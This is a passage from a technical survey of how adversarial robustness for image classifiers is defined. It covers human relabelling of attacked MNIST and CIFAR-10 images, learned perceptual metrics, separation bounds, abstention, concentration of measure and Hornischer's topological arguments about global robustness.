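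In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the same researchers extended the experiment by adding a radius of 0.4 and digits that one of them altered by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. For 98 of the study's 100 unmodified digits, everyone who labelled the digit gave it the same label.

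| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| l0, by program | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures depend on how many people must agree before a digit counts as having a new label. Jacobsen and colleagues obtain 55% and 21% by taking each digit's most common label. When they require 70% of people to agree on the new label, the figures fall to 48% and 14%. The later paper gives 55% as the figure under the 70% requirement, but its counts for the l0 digits then add up to 107 out of 100, so 48% is more plausible.

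Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks agreed with people's new labels. At a radius of 0.3, there were only 21 relabelled digits. An ordinary network agreed with people on seven of them (33%), and a network adversarially trained for that radius agreed on none. The 2019 paper also reports 0% for its ordinary network, so this comparison is weak evidence that robust training caused the errors. As better evidence, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at l-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew.

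They also tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any l-infinity change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered within this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to chance for ten classes. The proof is correct, but it is based on the assumption that the original label is right throughout the ball.

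Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the dataset contains few borderline shapes. It also contains cues that people would not rely on, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under l-infinity changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, although those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

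These results date from 2019 and 2020, when MNIST was the only vision dataset on which networks were robust at such large radii. A radius of 0.4 is more than twelve times the 8/255 now typically used for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST percentages are a poor guide to the size of the problem on CIFAR-10.

### Why changing the radius is not enough

The difficulty does not depend on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. If a distance is not aligned, some image x is at least as close to an image x₂ with a different label as it is to an image x₁ with the same label. Any ball around x that contains x₁ then also contains x₂, so a classifier that keeps x's label throughout the ball mislabels x₂. A ball small enough to exclude x₂ also excludes x₁, so a classifier can be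 robust on that ball and still mislabel x₁.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. However, alignment is a very strict condition that requires every picture of a dog to be closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. A distance that only has to rank small alterations correctly could be much easier to find, and the proof does not rule this out.

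### How high a robust accuracy is worth seeking

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines the usual CIFAR-10 ball, with a radius of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the paper's WideResNet-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and were right on about 64% of them on average. If people were also right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

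Bartoldson and colleagues count an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images are invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images show no clear object.

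On these figures, the highest score worth seeking is a little above 90%. A network that labelled every image correctly except the 727 invalid ones would score 92.73%. To score higher, it would have to give some images a label that people can no longer see in them. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. They estimate that closing the remaining gap to human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

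Their scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data, also level off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three raters, all on the research team. It also assumes that people are right on all 7,371 remaining images, which may be too generous, because the network might keep the original label on some images where people see something else. Finally, AutoAttack's changes were tailored to fool this particular network, so an attack on another network would produce different images and perhaps a different ceiling.

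In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected alterations most of the time at a radius of 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255, which supports the view that 8/255 is not a negligible change. But people can notice an alteration and still see the same object. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives more direct evidence about labels. A lecture audience, choosing from a limited set of classes, agreed with the wrong label that the attack had targeted. This evidence is informal, and the note is part of a dispute about how robust one defence is, but it agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues that some benchmark "errors" match what people see.

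### Learned perceptual distances

If pixel distances do not match human judgement, one remedy is to learn a distance that does. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the values inside it. Its formula, as *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives it, can be written

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p w_l ‖φ_l,p(x) − φ_l,p(y)‖₂².

Here φ_l,p(x) is the normalised list of values that layer l produces at position p for image x, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. The weights w_l, trained to match human judgements of similarity, control how much each layer counts. DreamSim is a later learned distance that uses larger networks.

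The definition of robustness keeps its form when LPIPS replaces the norm:

LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a limit of this kind and tests it against human perception. The study covers l-infinity and l2 changes, JPEG-based changes, spatial distortions, recolouring and two attacks designed for LPIPS, each at three strengths. How easily people noticed a change correlated well with its LPIPS distance.

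Other measures based on perception have done less well. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) asked people when two images became just noticeably different. Pixel norms, SSIM and plain norms on a network's internal values all failed to match their answers. SSIM gives identical images a score of 1, but Sharif and colleagues found that it gives the horse and its slightly rotated copy only 0.36. It gives two pictures of different animals 0.89, which is higher than the 0.77 it gives one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. Combining several measures may not help. Requiring a change to be small on every measure excludes any harmless change that is large on even one, while requiring it to be small on only one admits any harmful change that is small on at least one.

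The networks that compute learned distances can also be attacked. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that neither LPIPS nor DreamSim is robust to adversarial perturbations. An attacker may therefore be able to inflate the distance between two images that look alike, so that a harmless change falls outside the ball. If an attack makes the distance too small, an image with a different correct label can fall inside the ball.

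The same work describes several ways to make learned distances more reliable. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim trains a network to imitate DreamSim, then fine-tunes it on human judgements. Because the network has Lipschitz constant 1, it is possible to prove a limit on how much an attack can change the distance. A third approach measures distance with adversarially trained CLIP models. The original difficulty partly returns, however, because LipSim's Lipschitz guarantee still needs a distance between the images themselves.

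### When the right distance is unknown during training

A developer might accept that some distance is right without knowing which one. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proves that robust classification can then require a much larger classifier. The paper constructs a task on which a small classifier can be robust if the distance is known before training, but no small classifier can be if an attacker chooses the distance afterwards.

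The distances are weighted Hamming metrics. An input is a list of features, each feature has a weight, and the distance between two inputs is the total weight of the features on which they differ. The attacker may make any change that keeps the distance from the original input below 1. A feature with weight 1 is therefore protected, because changing it makes the distance at least 1. In an input with n features, each unprotected feature has weight 1/n.

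A simplified version of the task has three features. Every input of class 0 consists of three encryptions of the digit 0, each made with a different key, and every input of class 1 consists of three encryptions of 1. The keys are very long, and without a key its encryption reveals nothing about the class. Two features are protected, so the attacker can replace only one. The outcome depends on what the classifier stores:

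- A classifier with all three keys decrypts every feature and takes the majority answer, which is right whichever feature the attacker replaces.
- A classifier with room for one key is also robust if its developer knows which features are protected, because it can store the key to one of those.
- If the attacker chooses the distance after training, the attacker leaves unprotected the one feature that the classifier can read, and replaces it with an encryption of the wrong digit. This costs 1/3 of the budget and changes the answer.

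The full theorem uses n features and keys of length ℓ. A classifier of size ℓ is enough for robustness when the distance is known, and size nℓ is enough for every distance in the family. An efficient attacker can fool any efficient classifier smaller than nℓ/2 by choosing the distance afterwards. With 100 features, a classifier for an unknown distance must therefore be at least 50 times as large as one for a known distance.

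The proof assumes that certain standard encryption problems are hard to solve, that the classifier's size is limited, and that the attacker can query the classifier to find out which features it uses. The task is also artificial. Recognising a dog in a photograph doesn't require decryption, and cues in natural images may overlap enough for one classifier to be robust under many distances. The theorem therefore shows that uncertainty about the distance can harm robustness, but leaves open whether it does so for images.

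### Norm balls as a minimum requirement

Norm balls are still useful. If people would give every image in a ball the same label, a classifier that labels the centre correctly but changes its answer elsewhere in the ball makes a mistake, whichever theory of similarity is right. Robustness on such a ball is therefore a minimum requirement. Stating it requires only a norm and a radius, and researchers can test it without asking people to label new images. Goodfellow (2018) defends norms as convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness in a norm "a useful benchmark task" while showing what it misses.

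This defence holds only while the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest image with a different correct label. The 727 invalid images suggest that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 photographs. Training a network to meet the requirement may also worsen its labelling of images outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on altered digits that people had relabelled, even though those digits were 0.3 or 0.4 from their originals.

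A radius that is safe for one image may be too large for another. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and warn that it may be difficult to set a consistent radius for a whole dataset. Sharif and colleagues consider giving each image its own radius, but this would require a reliable automatic way to find it or a person to check every image.

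## Demanding the same radius at every input

A proof that a classifier is robust at one input does not guarantee that it is robust at others. Global robustness with a fixed radius, which Hornischer calls uniform, requires the label to stay the same within ε of every allowed input. When the allowed inputs form one connected space, only classifiers that give every input the same label meet this requirement.

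### A chain of small steps

A behaviour is anything a classifier either does or does not do on a given input, such as labelling it "2". A behaviour is globally robust if, whenever it occurs on one input, it also occurs on every allowed input less than ε away. Hornischer proves in Theorem 1 of the 2025 article that if the allowed inputs form a path-connected part of Rⁿ, a globally robust behaviour occurs on all of them or on none.

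The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a robust behaviour occurs on an input s but not on an input s′.

1. Because the inputs are path-connected, a continuous path of allowed inputs leads from s to s′.
2. Points along this path form a finite chain s₀, s₁, …, s_N that starts at s, ends at s′ and has steps shorter than ε.
3. The behaviour occurs on s₀. It is robust, so it also occurs on s₁, which is less than ε away.
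4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂ and eventually to s_N. But s_N is s′, where the behaviour does not occur.

Finitely many steps are enough because a path is a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. Every continuous function on a closed and bounded interval is uniformly continuous, so a single δ works for the tolerance ε along the whole path. Dividing the interval into more than 1/δ equal parts makes every step short enough.

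The 10,000-pixel classifier shows where such a chain fails. With ε = 0.04 in l2, a chain can start from the image with margin 10. A step of length 0.03 in the worst direction lowers the margin by 3, so the margins along the chain are 10, 7, 4, 1 and −2. The first four images get the answer "yes" and the fifth gets "no". The fourth image is 0.03 from an image with a different answer, so the classifier is not robust there. A smaller ε requires a longer chain, but the answer still changes at some step.

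If every combination of pixel values is allowed, a straight line connects any two images. No pixel has to change by more than 1, so 32 steps of at most 8/255 lead from any CIFAR-10 image to any other. Most images along the way are blends that no camera would produce. Hornischer allows only realistic images, but the theorem then depends on the assumption that any realistic image can change continuously into any other while staying realistic. Hornischer finds this intuitively plausible but does not argue for it further.

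The theorem also requires the path to be continuous in the metric that measures the steps, although Hornischer's wording allows any metric. Suppose any two different inputs are at distance 1. With ε = 0.5, no other input lies within ε of a given input, so every behaviour is robust and the theorem fails. Metrics that come from norms do not cause this problem.

Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. Suppose the person can know they feel cold whenever they do. Reliable knowledge requires that they also feel cold a millisecond later, and repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that they feel cold at noon.

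### Clusters of inputs

The proof uses the path only to obtain the chain, so Hornischer also gives a version for spaces that are not path-connected. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of allowed inputs with steps shorter than ε links them. A globally robust behaviour then occurs at every input in a cluster or at none.

Conversely, a classifier that gives each cluster a single label is robust everywhere, because all inputs less than ε from a given input are in that input's cluster. So a classifier meets the definition exactly when its label is constant on each cluster.

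The clusters depend on ε. Suppose the allowed inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2. With ε = 0.2, no step crosses the gap, so there are two clusters and a robust classifier may give them different labels. With ε = 0.6, a step from 1 to 1.5 is short enough, so all the inputs form one cluster and only a constant classifier is robust.

Even when stored digitally, images form a single cluster at any l-infinity radius above 1/255. The possible 8-bit images are a finite set, so no continuous path connects them, but changing pixel values by 1/255 at a time can turn any image into any other.

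Hornischer considers the result harmless when the classes form separate clusters, because a good classifier should then give each cluster one label. It is a serious problem for tasks in which some inputs lie within ε of inputs from both classes.

### When every input is allowed

Izza and Marques-Silva likewise show that, when features can take any real value, no non-constant classifier is globally robust, for any ε and any lp norm with p ≥ 1. Hornischer's theorem covers more cases, since it applies to any path-connected set of inputs and to single behaviours.

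Izza and Marques-Silva also show that at least one input fails the local definition at every radius. In their one-feature example, this input is the threshold, which gets label 1 while numbers arbitrarily close below it get label 0. All five training points pass at a small enough radius, so someone who tested only those could wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust everywhere.

They then searched for failures in five trained networks. Their program makes two copies of a network and uses a solver to look for two inputs within l-infinity distance ε that get different labels. For three networks, the solver found such a pair within 51 seconds at each of the radii 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001. For the other two, both convolutional, the search timed out after an hour at a radius of 0.1. By the theorem, such pairs exist for those networks too, so the timeouts only show that finding them can be difficult.

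Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from these results that claims of local robustness based on sampled inputs are necessarily incorrect. That conclusion is too strong, because a proof that the label is constant in the ball around one test image remains valid even if the classifier fails at another image. However, proofs at many test images do not establish robustness at every possible input.

Izza and Marques-Silva also discuss a weaker definition, which requires inputs within ε of each other to have numerical outputs within δ of each other, rather than the same label. The 10,000-pixel classifier can meet this definition, because an l2 change of 0.001 moves its score by at most 0.025. Its label can still change if the score starts just above 0.9, so they reject the definition for classification.

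### Robustness only around separated data

The chain argument requires the classifier to be robust at every input along the chain. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, require robustness only at inputs that the data distribution can produce. The classifier must give the correct label throughout the ball around each of these inputs, but it does not have to be robust at images in the ball that the distribution cannot produce, so the chain argument stops when the chain reaches such an image.

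Whether a classifier can be accurate and robust with the same radius at every input depends on the distance between classes. A data distribution is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust with radius r. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible example.

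To see why this works, take an input x of class y and an input x′ less than r away. The distance from x′ to class y is less than r. Every example of another class is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than r from x′. The classifier therefore gives x′ the label y. (At a distance of exactly r, two classes may tie.)

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that separation is also necessary. If a classifier is robust with radius ε at two inputs with different labels, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.

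Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image datasets in l-infinity. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column gives half the distance between training classes, the largest r for which the training set is r-separated.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Largest r for the training set |
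|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every row, the largest r exceeds the usual ε, although Yang and colleagues had to set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. They infer that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets. However, some work on MNIST uses a radius of 0.4, which exceeds the largest r of 0.369. At that radius, the balls around the two closest training digits of different classes overlap, so no classifier can label both balls correctly.

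These distances were measured on finite samples, and adding images can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some pictures of dogs may look like cats, but point out that such pictures are rare in clean datasets. However, if the altered digits that people relabelled for Tramèr and colleagues count as possible inputs, some classes of digits are at most 0.3 apart, not 0.737. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues would likewise reduce the separation between CIFAR-10 classes.

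The existence proof also does not show how to train the classifier. It uses the distance to every possible example of a class, while a developer has only the training images. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the most robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and emphasises the amount of training data.

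Separation also conflicts with Hornischer's account of realistic images. If a path of realistic images leads from a dog to a truck and every image on it has a correct label, that label changes somewhere along the path, and the classes on either side of the change are arbitrarily close together. Data can be separated only if some images between the classes never occur or have no correct label.

### An abstain label near the boundary

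A classifier can also leave a gap between its own decision regions. Leino and colleagues add a label ⊥, which means that the classifier abstains. Their definition of global robustness requires, for all inputs x₁ and x₂:

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

Two inputs within ε of each other cannot have different ordinary labels, but the classifier may give one an ordinary label and abstain on the other. A chain from "yes" to "no" must therefore pass through inputs on which the classifier abstains.

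Any classifier can be modified to meet this definition. The modified classifier keeps the original label wherever the original is robust with radius ε/2, and abstains everywhere else. Two inputs within ε of each other cannot keep different labels, because the original classifier would have to assign both labels to the point halfway between them.

For the 10,000-pixel classifier and an l2 radius of ε = 0.1, the modified classifier abstains on inputs within 0.05 of the boundary. It answers "yes" if the weighted sum is above 7.197, "no" if it is at most −2.803, and abstains in between. Only an input change of l2 length greater than 0.1 can turn a "yes" into a "no".

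Checking exactly whether a deep network is robust at each input is slow, so Leino and colleagues build networks that abstain based on Lipschitz bounds. They report 63% verified robust accuracy on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58, several percentage points above earlier results.

A classifier that always abstains meets the definition trivially, as Leino and colleagues note, so the definition is useful only together with a measure of how often the classifier gives a correct label. Ideally, the classifier would abstain only on images unlike any in the data.

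Abstaining also does not remove every sudden change, because an arbitrarily small change to an input just inside the "yes" region can make the classifier abstain. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker can exploit this to make a classifier less useful. The attack may cause only delay if a person can review the difficult cases, but a self-driving car that abstains at a stop sign still has to stop or keep going.

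### Robustness only for confident answers

Another way to weaken the requirement is to apply it only to inputs that the classifier labels with enough confidence. One measure of confidence is the margin, the amount by which the winning score exceeds the runner-up. The requirement for a confidence level c is then:

if the confidence at x is at least c and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x).

The requirement does not apply at x′ if the classifier has low confidence there, so a chain can continue from x′ to an input with another label without violating the definition.

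In the 10,000-pixel example, an l2 change of 0.01 lowers the weighted sum by at most 1. Every "yes" with a score above about 0.961 is therefore robust at that radius. At a radius of 0.1, the score has to be above about 0.999995.

A classifier that meets the confidence requirement also meets the definition of Leino and colleagues if it abstains whenever its confidence is below c, because two confident inputs within ε of each other must have the same label. The confidence requirement is stricter because it also determines the label of unconfident inputs near a confident one.

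*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines a network's minimal globally robust bound as the lowest confidence level that is enough for robustness. Its verifier, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper limits on this bound and narrows the gap between them as it runs. With a three-hour time limit, the average gap was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing global robustness verifier, and VHAGaR was about 130 times as fast.

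The same confidence level can mean different things for different networks. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but divides every margin by 1,000. If no input then reaches the level c, the network meets the requirement without becoming more robust. A useful result must therefore report the share of realistic inputs that reach c. High confidence is not a reliable sign of robustness either, since ordinary networks often mislabel adversarial examples with high confidence.

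### How many points lie near the boundary

Hornischer's theorem guarantees that a non-constant classifier fails somewhere, but not that it fails often. In many high-dimensional spaces, it does fail often if inputs are spread out evenly, because almost all points lie close to any region that covers at least half of the space. This phenomenon is called concentration of measure.

Shafahi and colleagues begin with the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in Rⁿ. They measure distance along its surface. By a classical result, of all regions that cover at least half of the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points within ε of it. The share of the whole sphere farther than ε from any such region is therefore at most

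√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 2.3 points in a million. A looser bound, 2exp(−nε²/2), gives about 7.5 in a million. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses this looser form to bound the size of a spherical cap, the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut. Both figures are shares of the whole sphere, so if a classifier divides the sphere into two equal regions, at most about 4.7 in a million of the points in either region are farther than 0.05 from the other.

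The reason is easiest to see for two half-spheres that meet at the equator. The height of a point above the equator is one of its n coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. A height of 0.05 is five times that and therefore very rare. In three dimensions, by contrast, about 47.5% of the sphere's surface is more than 0.05 above the equator.

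Shafahi and colleagues apply this to any classifier and any class whose decision region covers at most half of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of the class's inputs, divided by the density they would have if spread evenly over the sphere. In the example, at least a fraction 1 − 0.0000023·V of the class's inputs are either misclassified or within 0.05 of an input with another label. If the inputs are spread evenly, V is 1, so almost every input fails. Abstention does not help much here, because the classifier would have to abstain on almost the whole sphere.

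Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar results for cubes and balls. In l2, the share of the cube farther than ε from a region that covers half of it is at most

exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues mistakenly has 2π in place of π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this.) The bound is about 0.7% for ε = 1 and less than one in three million for ε = 2. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, n, but the longest distance in the cube is √n, or 100 for 10,000 pixels, so the same ε becomes a smaller fraction of the cube's size as n grows.

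In the l-infinity norm, by contrast, a classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5 is robust at a radius of 8/255 unless that pixel is within 8/255 of 0.5. It is therefore robust on about 94% of the cube, however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues found that their bound for the cube is weak in l-infinity, and that some regions come close to attaining it. Concentration of measure therefore does not by itself explain failures on the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark.

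### Why images may not obey the limit

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube and has a very high density there. On the sphere in the example, the guarantee disappears once V exceeds about 430,000.

In high dimensions, data with very little structure can reach such densities. Suppose every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image stays within one half of its range and the images are otherwise evenly spread. They occupy 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the cube, so their density is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹⁰. The l2 bound then guarantees nothing for any ε below about 47, almost half of the longest distance in the cube.

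Shafahi and colleagues use enlarged MNIST digits to show that more pixels need not make robustness harder to achieve. Replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b² and the l2 distance between any two digits by b. They prove that the smallest l2 change that can fool every classifier also grows by a factor of b, so it remains the same fraction of the image's l2 norm. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, but ordinary networks became easier to fool on larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to training.

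Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The two datasets have nearly the same number of dimensions, 3,072 and 3,136, but networks were much less robust on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the greater variety within CIFAR-10's classes explains at least part of the difference. The explanation is informal because nobody knows the true density of either dataset.

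Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space the classes occupy in three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten generative models. They fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With λ = 0.80, the cube bound guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per colour value is above roughly 0.25, but their attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

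The estimates of λ are rough. A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering the originals. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the number of images, so the box may look too small. Still, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to apply to their attacks. A small volume also does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must be far enough apart.

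Networks became easier to fool as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same images at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly fell from 0.000667 to 0.0000219. The l2 length of the change rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, but the length of the images grew about 6.25-fold, so the change became much smaller relative to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

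## Robustness as some open neighbourhood, and why continuous networks pass

The constant-only result holds only if the radius stays the same all the way to the decision boundary. Hornischer therefore turns to non-uniform robustness, which lets the radius shrink near the boundary. A behaviour is robust at an input s if, for some ε > 0, it occurs at every allowed input less than ε away from s.

Equivalently, a behaviour is robust at s if it occurs throughout some open set that contains s. This version does not mention distance. It is equivalent because an open ball around s is such a set, and any open set that contains s also contains an open ball around s. All norms on Rⁿ give the same open sets, so a behaviour that is robust at s in l2 is also robust there in l1 and l-infinity. Hornischer considers this a crucial advantage, because researchers use several distances and have not settled which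 is right.

The advantage does not extend to l0, the number of pixels that differ, although Hornischer lists it among the distances in use. This distance is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double its l0 length. Two different images differ in at least one pixel, so the open l0 ball of radius 1 around an image contains only that image. Every behaviour that occurs at an input is therefore robust there under l0.

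The chain argument from the constant-only result does not work against the weaker definition, which guarantees the same answer only for steps shorter than the current radius. A chain of such steps need never reach the boundary. In the 10,000-pixel classifier, the image with margin 10 has an l2 radius of 0.1. A step of half that length in the worst direction lowers the margin to 5 and the radius to 0.05. Another step of half the new radius lowers the margin to 2.5. After ten such steps the margin is about 0.01, and the answer is still "yes".

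### Robustness as an interior

A behaviour is robust at exactly the interior points of its region, the set of inputs on which it occurs. This links the definition to modal logic, which studies the operators □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly"). McKinsey and Tarski connected these operators with topology in *The Algebra of Topology* (1944), and Goldblatt and Hodkinson describe the connection in modern terms in *Spatial logic of modal mu-calculus and tangled closure operators* (2016). Each sentence φ corresponds to the set of points at which it is true. The sentence □φ is true at the interior points of that set, and ◇φ at the points of its closure.

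Hornischer reads □φ as "the classifier robustly shows behaviour φ". ◇φ then means that φ occurs at the input itself or at inputs arbitrarily close to it.

McKinsey and Tarski also found the general laws of □. In Rⁿ, and in every other separable metric space without isolated points, they are the laws of a system called S4. (Later work removed the condition of separability.) S4 adds two axioms to the basic rules of modal logic:

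- □φ → φ. If a behaviour is robust at an input, it occurs there.
- □φ → □□φ. If a behaviour is robust at an input, it is also robust at all inputs close enough to that one.

The second axiom can fail when the radius is fixed. Suppose a behaviour occurs on the numbers between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. The behaviour is robust at 0.15, because every number less than 0.1 away lies between 0.05 and 0.25. It is not robust at 0.06, which is less than 0.1 from 0.15. If robustness requires only some open neighbourhood, the behaviour is robust at every number between 0 and 1.

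A behaviour is globally robust if it is robust wherever it occurs, meaning that φ → □φ holds at every input. This is true exactly when every point of the behaviour's region is an interior point, which means that the region is open. Unlike the fixed-radius definition, this one allows behaviours that occur on some inputs and not on others, because many open sets are neither empty nor the whole space.

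### The stop-sign argument

Hornischer then argues that the definition is too weak. His example is the stop-sign network, which answers "yes" when its score N(s) for an image s exceeds 0.9. The argument has four steps:

1. N is a continuous function from Rⁿ to the interval [0, 1], as it is for typical networks.
2. The "yes" region is the preimage of (0.9, 1], the set of images that N maps into that interval.
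3. The interval (0.9, 1] is open within [0, 1]. Even 1 is an interior point, because there are no scores above it.
4. The preimage of an open set under a continuous function is open, so the "yes" region is open and "yes" is globally robust.

The fourth step follows from the definition of continuity. If an image has a score of 0.93, there is a δ > 0 such that every image within δ of it has a score less than 0.03 away from 0.93, and hence above 0.9. The same reasoning works for any score s above the 0.9 threshold, with s − 0.9 in place of 0.03.

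These steps don't depend on the network's weights or training data, so the definition is vacuous for "yes" answers. A network with random weights passes, and so does one trained to answer "yes" to pictures of trees.

A badly behaved score shows how little the definition requires. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the score be

N(x) = (1 + sin(2,000πx))/2.

The score is continuous and completes 1,000 waves between 0 and 1. It exceeds 0.9 on about a fifth of each wave, so the "yes" region consists of 1,000 intervals, each about 0.0002 wide. Every "yes" input is therefore within about 0.0001 of a "no" input. The "yes" answer is still globally robust, and would be even with a million waves.

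Adversarial examples also satisfy this definition. Huang and colleagues prove that if a network is continuous at an input and one label scores strictly higher than the others, then all inputs in some ball around that input get the same label. They point out that this holds even when the label is wrong. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, show a picture of a pig that a vision system labels "airliner" after faint noise is added. If the system is continuous and neither picture produces a tie for the top score, "pig" is robust at the original and "airliner" is robust at the altered version, so the definition does not count the attack as a failure at either picture.

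Continuous networks still pass if we restrict the inputs to realistic images, because a function that is continuous on Rⁿ is also continuous on any subset of it. The realistic images with scores above 0.9 therefore form an open set within the space of realistic images.

A discontinuous network can also pass. Suppose a single unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of the pixels exceeds ln 9, and 0 otherwise. Its score jumps at the threshold, but its "yes" region is the same open set as the 10,000-pixel classifier's.

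### Why "no" is different

Hornischer's argument establishes robustness under this definition only for "yes" answers, although he writes in his summary that every classifier turns out to be robust. The "no" region is the preimage of the closed interval [0, 0.9], so it is closed and may not be open.

A closed region can also be open, but the "no" region can't be if the inputs form a connected space and the network gives both answers. A space is connected if it is not the union of two non-empty open sets with no points in common. If the "no" region were open, the "yes" and "no" regions would be such a pair. So "no" fails the definition for every continuous stop-sign classifier that gives both answers on a connected space. All the failures occur at inputs that score exactly 0.9.

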